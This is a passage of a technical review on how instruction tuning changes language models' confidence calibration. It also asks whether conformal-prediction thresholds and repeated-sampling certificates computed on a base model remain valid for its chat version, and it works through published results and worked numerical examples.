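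Fifteen of the eighteen accuracies in the study are exact multiples of 1/285, which suggests that most runs used only 285 questions, five for each of MMLU's 57 subjects. With so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated model would typically show an ECE of around 0.05, so most of the base models can't be distinguished from perfectly calibrated ones. A difference of 0.02 or 0.03 for a single model could also be chance, so I wouldn't read much into the result for Llama 3.1 70B, where the template appears to have worsened calibration slightly more than the tuning did (0.029 against 0.022).

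The template raised the error in all six pairs, so it probably does make calibration worse. Some of the increase may come from the wording, because the plain prompt introduces "a multiple-choice question (with answer)" while the chat prompt asks the model to answer one. Most of the average loss still comes from the change in weights, and the Gemma and Qwen models lost far more than the Llama models.

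*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) measures calibration loss across the stages of training by counting high-confidence errors. In the Tulu 3 series, supervised fine-tuning alone raised the count from 63 (0.28%) to 258 (1.16%). Answers stayed at about three tokens, so length can't explain the rise. Across Mistral and Llama models, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards increased the number of high-confidence errors by up to 13.7 times.

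These counts support the view that supervised fine-tuning can do harm by itself, but they don't measure calibration. A model that answers 1,000 questions with 99% confidence and gets 99% of them right makes 10 confident errors. If it learns to answer 4,000 questions that well, it makes 40 and is still perfectly calibrated.

### When nearly every answer gets full confidence

Near-total certainty is common beyond the Gemma models. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* compared letter probabilities in base, tuned and reasoning models on four multiple-choice datasets. Many tuned models showed polarization, the paper's term for putting nearly all their probability on one letter, whatever the question. Mistral's models were an exception, which fits Mistral 7B's small calibration losses in the multilingual study.

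A model can have a low ECE even when its confidence is polarized. A model that is certain of every answer and right 95% of the time has an ECE of only 0.05, but its confidence can't be used to identify the wrong 5%. The same model would have an ECE of 0.50 on questions where it is still certain but right only half the time. A low ECE on an easy benchmark is therefore no reason to expect a low one on harder questions.

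Calibration varied among models trained to reason step by step. The letter probabilities of gpt-oss and Magistral collapsed much like those of ordinary chat models. DeepSeek-R1 and the reasoning version of Qwen3 weighed several options in their reasoning and were calibrated about as well as the base models or better. The benchmark paper suggests that differences in training explain this, but the developers haven't disclosed enough to test it.

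### Asking for confidence instead of reading it off

Letter probabilities are only one source of confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues repeated their comparison with P(True), stated percentages and the seven-step verbal scale. This time they asked about each of the four options in turn. The ECE values, averaged over the six model pairs, were:

| Source of confidence | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat template |
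|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.096 | 0.272 | 0.288 |
| Stated percentage | 0.393 | 0.548 | 0.608 |
| Verbal scale | 0.340 | 0.453 | 0.501 |

Tuning increased the error for every model with every source. The template's effect was less consistent. With P(True), it lowered the error for three of the six tuned models.

These values are much higher than those for letter probabilities, partly because three quarters of the judged answers are wrong by design. A model that always output "100%" would have an ECE of 0.75. Gemma 3 4B reached 0.713 with stated percentages, so it must have given high percentages to nearly every option, including options that contradict each other.

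The results are compatible with *Just Ask for Calibration*, which found in 2023 that stated confidence was better calibrated than the model's own probabilities for ChatGPT and GPT-4. For GPT-4, this was true even after rescaling the probabilities with a fitted temperature. That study compared the two sources only in chat models, whereas the comparison of base and tuned models measures how tuning changes each source. Stated confidence could get worse with tuning and still be better calibrated than the tuned model's probabilities.

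The results also conflict, since P(True) did much better than stated percentages in the six tuned open models but worse in ChatGPT. The models differed, and so did the answers they judged, which can change ECE even when the model stays the same. Suppose a chat model always states 90% confidence and gets 70% of its answers right. Its ECE is 0.20 on the answers it chose but 0.65 on all four options, of which only 25% are correct. The first test is closer to what a user sees.

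An older comparison suggests that tuning can improve how well some confidence methods rank answers. Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024), in *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, tested five methods on base and tuned versions of four Falcon and Mistral models. One task was to tell true statements from false ones, such as "Victor Hugo was born in China". Methods that question the model directly, using either its stated confidence or the probability it gives to "Yes", always worked better on the tuned version.

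Their metric, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures ranking but not calibration. The base models may also have done badly because they didn't follow the prompt. A small classifier trained on the model's internal activations beat every method that needed no training. On the harder task of predicting from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly, most of the other methods performed near or below chance.

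### What base models can express

The base models' errors of 0.34 and 0.39 show that a model can have calibrated probabilities without expressing calibrated confidence in words. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) put each candidate answer into a sentence, such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan", and rescaled the probabilities of the competing sentences to add up to one. They then added words of doubt or certainty to see whether the model's confidence changed.

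The ten next-token models tested, with up to 7 billion parameters, were overconfident even without the added words. Their calibration error ranged from 0.077 for Gemma 7B to about 0.30 for the smallest models. These results are compatible with the good results with lettered options because rescaled sentence probabilities are a different measure of confidence.

Adding "possibly" reduced the overconfidence of the three best-performing models, and "certainly" increased it, as we would hope. The effect was small, with "possibly" lowering the calibration error by at most 0.014. Percentages didn't help, since starting the sentence with either "I'm 0% confident that" or "I'm 100% confident that" raised the calibration error in all ten models.

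Using several wordings of the same sentence helped more. Suppose four of five wordings give the same answer, with confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, and the fifth gives a different one. The combined confidence is the sum of those four divided by five, or 0.66, so the fifth wording lowers the combined confidence. The method reduced the calibration error of OPT 6.7B from 0.154 to 0.029, but it didn't help Gemma 7B.

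Kissling and colleagues got their best calibration by selecting the answer from the wording with the lowest confidence. In the example, if the fifth wording had a confidence of 0.6, they would select its answer and give it a confidence of 0.12. This confidence may be well calibrated, but few users would want the answer.

### Confidence in a model's own answers

A chat template marks who wrote each part of a conversation, and this affects a tuned model's confidence in an answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer to the same question either in the assistant's turn or in the user's message, then asked the tuned model how likely the answer was to be correct. Confidence was higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own, by an average of 15.8 points with P(True), 18.1 with stated percentages and 26.8 with the verbal scale.

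They call this an ownership bias. It is the opposite of sycophancy, which would raise confidence in the user's answer. They argue that an answer in the assistant's turn is normally one to which the model assigned a high probability, so its presence there counts as evidence for it. In this experiment its presence was not evidence, because the researchers inserted each of the four options there, one at a time.

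Kadavath and colleagues had already noticed a different effect, that models rate their own samples as more plausible. Their models had no information about who wrote an answer, so the effect had to come from the answer itself. The newer experiment keeps the answer fixed and changes its apparent author. In two of the three methods, the wording also changes slightly, from "your answer" to "the answer", which may contribute to the difference.

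The remedy follows directly. A system can let the model answer, then open a new prompt that presents the answer as the user's and ask for a confidence. This needs no retraining. The average ECE values on MMLU were:

| Source of confidence | Base | Tuned, own answer | Tuned, user's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.096 | 0.288 | 0.190 |
| Stated percentage | 0.393 | 0.608 | 0.429 |
| Verbal scale | 0.340 | 0.501 | 0.240 |

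With P(True), the change recovers about half of the calibration lost between the base and tuned models. With the verbal scale, the tuned models are better calibrated than their base versions. The gains vary widely between models. On the verbal scale, Qwen3 30B's error fell from 0.567 to 0.131, while Llama 3.1 70B's fell only from 0.451 to 0.426.

Part of the gain comes simply from lower confidence. Only one option in four is correct, so almost anything that lowers confidence across the board will lower the ECE. Giving every option 25% would bring the ECE to zero and produce a Brier score of 0.188. With the remedy, the average Brier score was 0.181 for the verbal scale, 0.208 for P(True) and 0.352 for stated percentages, so on average only the verbal scale beat the constant 25%, and only slightly. The two Qwen models did far better with the verbal scale, at about 0.06. Some of the improvement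 is useful, though. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer came from the user and as high as 60% when it came from the assistant.

The bias also appears without a list of options. On an open-ended version of MMLU, models were 7.5 to 19.6 points more confident in answers presented as their own, depending on the source. GPT-5.2, a closed model, showed the same bias on the multiple-choice version, where its ECE was 0.08 to 0.11 higher for its own answers. GPT-5.2 has no public base version for comparison, so this result doesn't show how much calibration it lost in tuning.

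### Longer answers and open questions

Most of these results come from answers that are a single letter or a short judgment, but people often ask chat models for explanations. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* tested longer answers to science and mathematics questions. Twelve tuned and reasoning models produced 685,000 responses, which averaged from about 290 tokens on simple arithmetic problems to 2,400 on graduate-level science questions.

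Stated confidence was mostly high whether or not the answer was right. P(True) is itself the probability of a letter, so it was often close to 1 for the same reason as the other letter probabilities. A third method multiplied the model's confidence in each token, which drove the result towards zero for any long answer. Only agreement among ten sampled answers followed accuracy well.

This seems to conflict with the finding of Nakkiran and colleagues that step-by-step reasoning breaks the calibration of sampled answers. The results may differ because the studies measure calibration differently. The benchmark's summary statistic is the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which can be perfect even if the confidence is wrong in every bin. For example, accuracies of 60%, 80% and 100% at confidences of 40%, 60% and 80% give a correlation of 1, though the model is underconfident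 by 20 points throughout. The benchmark paper also describes its calibration plots as well aligned, so the good result is probably not just an artefact of the statistic. But the correlation can't show that agreement among sampled answers is well calibrated in the cases where Nakkiran and colleagues found underconfidence.

The long-answer test left out base models because they didn't handle the task well enough. It therefore shows which source of confidence is most reliable in a chat model, but it can't show how much instruction tuning worsened calibration on long answers.

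For short factual answers, a multiple-choice comparison can give the wrong size for the calibration loss and even the wrong direction. In the earlier invented example, a tuned model gives an obscure correct figure a probability of 15% and a common wrong one 40%. If the test offers the correct figure and three unlikely alternatives with a combined probability of 10%, rescaling the four to sum to 100% gives the correct figure 60%. Over many such questions, the model would always be right with 60% confidence, so it would be underconfident by 40 points. In open answers, its most frequent answer would always be wrong with 40% confidence, so it would be overconfident by 40 points.

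An ECE measured with four answer options also depends partly on the number of options. When Kissling and colleagues offered more options, the next-token models' confidence fell faster than their accuracy, so the calibration error shrank.

Tuning affected Gemma 3 27B's accuracy differently on the two kinds of test. Its accuracy on MMLU rose slightly, from 73.0% to 74.5%, while its accuracy on the areas of places fell by a third in Khalil and Mourad's probe. The MMLU comparison therefore measures the loss of calibration on a set of questions where the model lost no accuracy. It doesn't show whether confidence also fell on the questions about areas. The sampling experiments found overconfidence in many tuned models on open questions, so the problem isn't limited to multiple-choice letters. But those experiments used different questions and models, so they don't show what happened to Gemma's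 confidence on the area questions either.

When an answer makes several claims, even what to measure is unsettled. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that ECE needs one confidence value and one right-or-wrong verdict for each answer. But a paragraph about Lake Vygozero might give the correct area and the wrong depth, and a single value can't represent high confidence in the area and low confidence in the depth.

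## Does a conformal guarantee computed on a base model hold for its chat version?

Split conformal prediction can give even an overconfident model a valid guarantee, but the guarantee applies only to the model that supplied the confidence values. A guarantee computed on a base model therefore does not apply to its chat version.

### Split conformal prediction on a four-option question

Suppose a team wants answer sets that contain the correct option for at least 90% of four-option questions. It has 99 labelled questions that played no part in training the model. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the procedure in four steps, which in this case are:

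1. Run the model on each labelled question and read off the probability of each letter.
2. Give each question the score $s = 1 - p(\text{correct letter})$. A high score means that the model gave the correct answer little probability.
3. Sort the scores and take the one with rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the threshold $\hat q$, where $n$ is the number of labelled questions and $\alpha$ is the acceptable rate of misses. With $n = 99$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, this is the 90th smallest score.
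4. For a new question, keep every option for which $1 - p$ is at most $\hat q$.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the sets keep every option with a probability of at least 0.15. A new question with probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05 gets a set containing the first two options. The guarantee for a new question $X$ with correct answer $Y$ and answer set $C(X)$ is

$$\Pr(Y \in C(X)) \geq 1 - \alpha$$

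To see why, add the new question to the 99 labelled ones. Its correct answer also has a score, although nobody knows it yet. If the 100 scores are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set contains the correct answer whenever that rank is 90 or lower, which happens 90% of the time. (Ties can only raise the coverage.)

The proof uses exchangeability once, to show that all ranks are equally likely. It doesn't use the model's probabilities as estimates of how likely an answer is to be correct, so they don't have to be calibrated. In an extreme case from Ye and colleagues' results, Falcon-7B averaged 24.8% accuracy over five kinds of test, yet its sets contained the correct answer 90.2% of the time. Each question had six options, including "I don't know" and "None of the above", and Falcon-7B's accuracy was no better than guessing among the other four.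 Its sets contained the correct answer so often because they were large, averaging 3.75 options. Qwen-14B, with 74.0% accuracy, needed an average of only 2.17.

Correcting the probabilities first makes little difference to coverage. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports coverage within 0.006 of the target in all 24 settings, both with raw probabilities and after rescaling them by a fitted temperature. But the guarantee applies to average coverage over all questions, and coverage was much lower on some subjects. With a target of 0.90, one model's coverage was 0.81 on microbiology in English and 0.78 on surgery in Arabic.

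### Why the old threshold loses its guarantee

Now suppose the team replaces the base model with its chat version and keeps the threshold. The questions still come from the same source, but the 99 old scores came from the base model and the new score comes from the chat model. The new score is therefore no longer guaranteed to be equally likely to have any rank among the 100. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) gives an extreme example in which every old score is 0 and every new score is 1, so the threshold is 0 and coverage is 0%.

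A more realistic example uses the threshold from above, which keeps options with a probability of at least 0.15. The most likely of four options always has at least 0.25, so the set always includes it. Coverage is therefore the model's accuracy plus the share of questions on which the correct answer isn't the most likely option but still reaches 0.15. Here are invented figures for a base model and two possible chat versions:

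| Model | Correct answer comes first | Correct answer kept, but not first | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 70% | 20% | 90% |
| More confident chat version | 75% | 5% | 80% |
| Less confident chat version | 65% | 30% | 95% |

The first chat version is more accurate than the base model, but its coverage is ten points lower. When it is wrong, it puts so much probability on the wrong option that the correct one rarely reaches 0.15. The second chat version is less accurate but spreads its probability more widely, so coverage rises and the sets get larger. The team therefore can't tell from accuracy alone whether coverage has risen or fallen.

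The team can fix this by running the same 99 questions through the chat model and computing a new threshold. The team doesn't need new labels, because the correct letter doesn't depend on the model. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) prove in *Continual Calibration* that the full guarantee then holds again, provided the fine-tuning data didn't include the calibration questions. If it did, as may happen with public benchmark questions, the chat model could do better on them than on new questions, and the threshold would be too strict.

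The new sets may be less useful, though. To get back to 90% coverage, the more confident chat version's sets have to include the correct answer on another 10% of questions, which might mean keeping every option with a probability above 0.01. If a model puts all its probability on one letter, every other option has a score of 1. Unless the model is right at least about 90% of the time, its threshold will also be 1, and every set will contain all four options, which satisfies the guarantee but doesn't rule out any answers.

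### Can we limit the loss without recalibrating?

We can put a limit on how far coverage falls if we know how much the scores changed. Let $S_{\text{base}}$ and $S_{\text{chat}}$ be the scores that the two models give to the correct answer of a new question. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in probability that they assign to any set of values $A$:

$$d_{TV} = \sup_A \bigl|\Pr(S_{\text{base}} \in A) - \Pr(S_{\text{chat}} \in A)\bigr|$$

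"The score is at most $q$" is one such set, so for any fixed threshold $q$,

$$\Pr(S_{\text{chat}} \leq q) \geq \Pr(S_{\text{base}} \leq q) - d_{TV}$$

The left side is the chat model's coverage, and the first term on the right is the base model's. If the new question is independent of the calibration questions, we can average over all the thresholds that the base model's calibration data might have produced. The base model's coverage is then at least $1 - \alpha$, which gives

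$$\Pr(S_{\text{chat}} \leq \hat q) \geq 1 - \alpha - d_{TV}$$

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) proves a more general version and stresses that the loss of coverage depends on the change in the scores, not in the raw data. This matters here because both models answer the same questions.

The bound can be very loose because total variation includes every change in the scores, even changes far from the threshold. Suppose both the base model and the more confident chat version give the correct answer a probability of 0.90 when it comes first, 0.20 when the set keeps it in another position, and 0.05 when the set drops it. The distance is then 0.15, so the bound guarantees 75% coverage when actual coverage is 80%. If the chat model instead gives the correct answer 0.99 whenever it comes first, coverage stays at 80%, but the distance rises to 0.85 and the bound guarantees only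 5%.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is often smaller, because it compares only the probabilities that a score falls below each possible threshold. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) uses it to get generally tighter bounds. In the example, the bound is exactly 80% for the first chat model, but still only 15% for the second.

A bigger problem than looseness is that estimating either distance requires the chat model's scores for correct answers, and therefore labelled questions. With those questions, the team could instead measure coverage directly or restore the guarantee by computing a new threshold.

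Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, consider the total variation distance impractical to estimate without knowing the underlying densities, so they derive other bounds on the coverage gap, averaged over all target rates. One of these bounds needs no labels for the new data. On a multiple-choice question, we know the scores of all four options but not which one is correct, so the correct answer's score must lie between the lowest and the highest.

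The same idea gives bounds on coverage at a single threshold. Coverage is at least the share of questions on which the set contains all four options, and at most the share on which it contains any option. A confident chat model's sets always contain at least one option and almost never contain all four, so we learn only that coverage is between roughly 0 and 100%.

Correia and Louizos also try a narrower range. The lower end assumes the correct answer is a random option, and the upper end assumes the model's probabilities are exactly right. If the chat model's sets contain 1.2 options on average, the lower end is 30% (1.2 divided by four). The upper end is close to 100% for a confident model. The true scores fell inside the range in most of their image-classification tests, but this isn't guaranteed.

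Other bounds require knowing how the model was trained. Shihab and colleagues bound the change in coverage by how far the weights moved, multiplied by a set of constants. One of these is the most any answer's score can change per unit of movement, and nobody has a useful value for it in a large language model. *Federated Language Models Under Bandwidth Budgets* (2026) bounds the loss from reusing a threshold after an update by the training errors of the old and new models, both measured against the same ideal model. Reward training deliberately moves a model away from predicting text, so a base model and its chat version are unlikely to both be close to the same ideal model.

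### What fine-tuning did to coverage

Shihab and colleagues measured how much coverage a threshold loses when a model is fine-tuned. They fine-tuned five models from the Pythia, Llama 3 and Mistral families, with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, on eight sequences of tasks. One sequence started with sentiment in film reviews and moved on to paraphrases, grammar and logical relations between sentences. After each task, they checked how often sets built with an old threshold still contained the correct label on earlier tasks, against a target of 90%.

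On the seven sequences with fixed answer options, coverage fell by an average of 20.6 points, while accuracy fell by between 5 and 6. The gap was largest for Llama 3 8B, whose coverage fell from 0.92 to 0.61 over five tasks while its accuracy stayed within three points of its starting value. Methods designed to preserve accuracy during fine-tuning didn't prevent the loss of coverage. On the hardest sequence, mixing in some examples from earlier tasks reduced the accuracy loss to 1.7 points, but coverage still fell by 22.8 points.

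Stable accuracy is less impressive when a model had almost no accuracy to lose. In the paper's detailed example, Pythia 1.4B's coverage on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 0.87 to 0.34 after training on film reviews. Its accuracy on MNLI was only 30% to begin with, no better than guessing among the three possible labels. Coverage under the old threshold rose to 1.00 after training on the last task in the sequence.

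Shihab and colleagues also tested what predicts the change in coverage in this model. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the old and new scores explained 89% of the variation, while the change in accuracy explained only 18%. The 89% is less informative than it seems, because we would expect the distance and the change in coverage to move together. The change in coverage is the difference between the two score distributions at one threshold, and the distance is the largest such difference at any threshold. The 18% matters more in practice, since a team that monitors only accuracy would miss most of the changes in coverage.

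Refitting the threshold worked much better than the alternatives. For Llama 3 8B on the hardest sequence, the coverage losses were:

| Response to fine-tuning | Coverage loss in points |
|---|---|
| Keep the old threshold | 33.1 |
| Fit one threshold on the latest task only | 12.8 |
| Fit a temperature for each task | 11.4 |
| Fit one threshold on all tasks together | 5.6 |
| Fit a threshold for each task, with 200 examples | 1.8 |

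The remaining 1.8 points are consistent with the guarantee, which is an average over possible calibration samples. With 200 examples, chance alone typically moves a threshold's coverage about 2 points above or below 90%. With 1,000 examples, the reported loss was 0.6 points. A single threshold for all tasks did worse because it guarantees 90% coverage only for the mixture, so coverage can fall below 90% on some tasks if it is above 90% on others. Calibrating a chat model on a mixture of subjects carries the same risk.

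These runs used supervised fine-tuning on narrow tasks, with no conversations and no preference or reward training. They show that further training can invalidate a threshold while accuracy barely changes, but the size of the effect could be quite different for a chat model.

### What happens when only the settings change

A threshold can fail even if the weights come from the same trained model. Doula and Mühlhäuser tested eight models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on four benchmarks, in twelve settings that combined four temperatures with three levels of numerical precision. They did not vary tuning, and none of the models was a base model.

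They fixed the setting in which the model answers questions at a temperature of 0.5 and 4-bit precision, then computed thresholds in each of the twelve settings. The target was again 0.90, and these are the average coverages over the eight models:

| Benchmark | Threshold from the same setting | Average over the other 11 settings | Worst of the other 11 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.902 | 0.639 | 0.508 |
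| CommonsenseQA | 0.912 | 0.827 | 0.789 |
| DBPedia-14 | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.827 |

On the fourth benchmark, MobileActions, the average losses were only a few points. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and on harder questions models more often rank the correct answer second or third, where a small change in probability can push it out of the prediction set.

This can happen without any loss of knowledge. Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05 at a temperature of 1, and the second option is correct. A prediction set that includes every option with a probability of at least 0.15 contains the correct option. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become about 0.92, 0.07, 0.005 and 0.005, so the correct option falls below the threshold and is left out. The order of the options is the same, so the model's accuracy hasn't changed. Tuning that makes a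 model more confident would have a similar effect.

Some models gained coverage with mismatched thresholds rather than losing it. On DBPedia-14, average coverage ranged from 0.795 for one model to 0.946 for another. Doula and Mühlhäuser found no ordering of the settings that predicted the size of the effect.

Using the most permissive of the twelve thresholds restored coverage in nearly every case, but it made the sets larger. Choosing that threshold requires labelled results from every setting that might be in use, so someone moving from a base model to a chat model would have to calibrate on the chat model anyway.

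Even a threshold computed on the correct chat model may fail if the product runs it at a different temperature.

### The missing base-to-chat test

No published study appears to have computed a conformal threshold on a base model and applied it unchanged to its chat version. In the closest study, Ye and colleagues compared base and chat versions of Llama 2, but computed separate thresholds for each model. They used 10,000 questions for each of five tasks, half for calibration and half for testing, and aimed for 90% coverage.

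With the chat template, the chat models were less accurate and needed larger prediction sets than their base versions at all three sizes. With the base model's prompt format, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat models were more accurate than their base versions but still needed larger sets. Ye and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning tends to make models more uncertain.

These larger sets are consistent with the finding that tuning makes models overconfident, because the size of a conformal set measures how many options must be included to reach the target coverage, not how sure the model is. When an overconfident model is wrong, it gives the correct answer very little probability, so a threshold low enough to include that answer also lets in many wrong ones. Overconfidence could therefore produce the larger sets, although the comparison doesn't test this.

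The missing experiment needs only the letter probabilities of a base model and its chat version on the same labelled questions. We could compute the threshold from the base model on half of the questions, then count how often the chat model's sets leave out the correct answer on the other half. We can almost predict the result for the most extreme models. The tuned Gemma 3 4B put nearly all its probability on one letter for each question and got about 42% of its MMLU questions wrong. If the base threshold kept options with a probability above 0.15, nearly all its sets would contain a single option, so coverage would be close to its accuracy of 58%. The result is much harder to predict for models such as Llama 3.1 70B, whose confidence changed less.

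### Open-ended answers

When a question has no fixed answer options, researchers usually sample several answers and build the prediction set from those. Ye and colleagues drew 20 answers to each question from TriviaQA and aimed for 90% coverage, but the seven models reached only 76.5% to 88.9%. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) points out that no threshold can raise coverage above the share of questions for which at least one sampled answer is correct.

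Tuning can lower that ceiling, which is the share of questions whose correct answer is among the samples, and recalibration may then not reach the old coverage target. In Khalil and Mourad's probe of place areas, the ceiling was 0.95 for the base Gemma 3 27B and 0.69 for the tuned version. With the same small number of samples, sets with 90% coverage would be possible only for the base model. One solution is to calibrate only on questions whose correct answer was among the samples. The guarantee then applies only to such questions, so a 90% guarantee with a ceiling of 0.69 amounts to about 62% over all questions.

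A system can also give a single answer, or decline when it is too uncertain. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal calibration to control how often a model answers. This calibration step needs no labels, because it only compares the uncertainty of a new answer with that of earlier ones. A team could therefore refit it on a chat model using only typical questions.

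Xu and colleagues then derive a lower bound on how often the given answers are correct, using Bayes' rule:

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{answered}) = \frac{\Pr(\text{answered} \mid \text{correct})\,\Pr(\text{correct})}{\Pr(\text{answered})}$$

If a base model would be right on 50% of questions, and its uncertainty threshold lets it answer 60% of all questions, including 90% of those it would get right, then 75% of its answers are correct. If its chat version is equally accurate but its uncertainty is below the same threshold on every question, it answers everything and only 50% of its answers are correct.

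Their guarantee has a gap because the derivation treats the accuracy observed on the calibration questions as the model's true accuracy. With 200 questions, an observed accuracy of 50% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 43%, which would lower the 75% in the example to about 65%. A binomial lower bound on the accuracy would account for this sampling error.

In 2024, Mohri and Hashimoto introduced conformal factuality, a method for longer answers that make several claims. It removes uncertain claims from one answer instead of adding answers to a set. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) describe and extend this method in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*.

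Suppose a model makes four claims in a paragraph about Lake Vygozero. It correctly places the lake in Russia (uncertainty 0.05) and gives the right area (0.20), but gets the depth wrong (0.60). The fourth claim, about fishing, is true but has an uncertainty of 0.70. Any cut-off below 0.60 leaves only true claims, so the paragraph's score is 0.60. The researchers compute this score for each of 99 labelled answers and take the 10th smallest as the cut-off. By the same ranking argument as before, at least 90% of new answers will contain no false claims after filtering. An answer with no claims left also counts as a success, so the guarantee doesn't ensure that anything useful remains.

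A single cut-off can work better for some topics than for others. When Rubashevskii and colleagues calibrated Mistral 7B Instruct on inventions and landmarks together, the overall rate met the target, but the filter removed too many claims about inventions and too few about landmarks. They extended the method by training a small network to predict a suitable cut-off from the prompt, dividing the uncertainty values by that prediction, and calibrating the scaled values on separate data. This kept the overall guarantee and brought both topics closer to the target.

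Recalibration takes more work here than on multiple-choice questions. A chat model writes different claims from its base version, so the old labels don't apply and the new claims have to be checked. For this purpose, Rubashevskii and colleagues generated 300 answers in each of eight categories and had GPT-4o label the claims. Their guarantee is therefore about agreement with GPT-4o's labels, which may be wrong.

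## Does a certificate from repeated sampling hold for the chat version?

Conformal guarantees hold on average across questions. To certify one particular fact, a team can instead ask the model the same question many times and count the right answers. The resulting certificate doesn't require a calibrated model, but it covers only one set of weights, one prompt and one temperature. It doesn't extend to the chat version unless someone also measures how far the two models' answers differ, and certifying the chat model directly is usually less work.

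### From a count to a guaranteed success rate

Suppose we draw 64 independent answers about the area of Vygozero from a base model, counting unreadable ones as wrong, and all 64 are correct. The true success rate could still be below 100%, because a model that is right 99% of the time gets 64 out of 64 about half the time. A model that is right 80% of the time would do so in fewer than one in a million sets of 64 answers.

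The Clopper–Pearson method finds the success rate at which so good a result becomes too unlikely. For a one-sided 95% bound, that is the rate $p$ at which 64 correct answers out of 64 would happen 5% of the time:

$$p^{64} = 0.05, \qquad p = 0.05^{1/64} \approx 0.954$$

We can therefore certify with 95% confidence that the success rate is at least 95.4%. The 95% confidence means that the method gives a bound above the true rate at most 5% of the time.

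If only $k$ of $n$ answers are correct, the bound is the rate at which $k$ or more correct answers would happen with probability $\alpha$, here 5%. *RubricWorld* (2026), which uses these bounds to decide whether to accept changes to a grading rubric, gives the formula

$$L = \mathrm{Beta}^{-1}(\alpha;\, k,\, n-k+1)$$

where $\mathrm{Beta}^{-1}$ is a quantile of the beta distribution, a function that most statistics software includes. One wrong answer among the 64 lowers the bound from 0.954 to 0.928. High bounds are expensive, since certifying a success rate of 99% takes 299 correct answers in a row.

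A certificate applies to a model at a particular temperature. Khalil and Mourad found that very low temperatures made their 64 samples nearly identical. At a temperature of zero, the program always picks the most likely token, so all 64 samples are normally copies of one answer. If a model gives the right one-token answer a probability of 51% at a temperature of 1 and a wrong one 49%, it will always be right at zero. A certificate for the zero setting would be true but badly misleading about the same model at a temperature of 1.

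### Agreement without correctness

Unlike a count of correct answers, a certificate of stability doesn't require a reference answer, because it covers only how consistently the model gives the same answer. The method in *CITE* samples until it can certify which answer is the model's most common one or reaches a limit. In one test with a limit of 64 samples, it certified an answer on 72% of problems on average, and took about 22 samples when it succeeded.

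Suppose we ask a model for the capital of Australia 64 times and it answers "Sydney" every time. We can certify that it gives this answer at least 95.4% of the time, the same figure as for the lake. (Strictly, we should choose the answer to test before counting. If we take the answer from the first sample and test it on the other 63, the bound is still 95.4%.) To certify correctness, we compare the answers with "Canberra" instead. None of the 64 match, so we can certify only that the success rate is at most 4.6%.

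Models do repeat factual mistakes in this way. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) took TriviaQA questions that models had answered incorrectly and sampled three more answers to each. All three repeated the mistake for four of a DeepSeek model's nine errors and two of a Claude Sonnet model's eight. These numbers are small, but *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* found something similar on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. One small model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on half of the questions, and that answer was wrong on half of those.

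*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) points out that if a model's most likely answer is wrong, drawing more samples only reinforces the wrong vote. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, a majority vote over 64 samples is right only about 5% of the time.

A system can get a guarantee about correctness by combining agreement among sampled answers with labelled questions. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) groups sampled answers by meaning and then applies conformal calibration. According to the paper, a model doing the grouping might put wrong answers in the same group as the correct one. The coverage guarantee holds despite such errors, but a team would have to recalibrate after tuning, as with any conformal guarantee.

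### Tuning makes agreement easier to certify

In the earlier example of reward training, a calibrated model gave its first answer a probability of 60%, and training with a weak penalty raised this to 99%. The first answer was still right on only 60% of the questions. Before training, 64 samples would almost never all agree, but after training they would all agree on about 53 of every 100 such questions. Each of those 53 would get a stability certificate of 0.954, and about 21 of the certificates would be for wrong answers.

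A correctness certificate from the base model can also become false. On the 40 questions where the first answer is wrong, the base model still answers correctly 40% of the time. If 26 of 64 sampled answers were correct, we could certify a success rate of at least 30%. After training, the success rate on these questions falls to 1%. On the other 60 questions, it rises from 60% to 99%, so the base model's certificates stay true but greatly understate the chat model's success rate.

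Jang and colleagues measured how much real tuning narrows a model's answers. They gave models a target distribution, such as A with probability 70% and B with 30%, and asked for one choice per call. After 200 calls, they computed the total variation distance between the choices and the target, where 0 is a perfect match. A model that always chose A would have a distance of 0.30. The averages over five targets were:

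| Model family | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

All three base models also sampled poorly on both uneven five-option targets, and tuning didn't always make sampling worse. On the 70/30 target, the tuned Llama came within 0.02, while its base version was off by 0.15.

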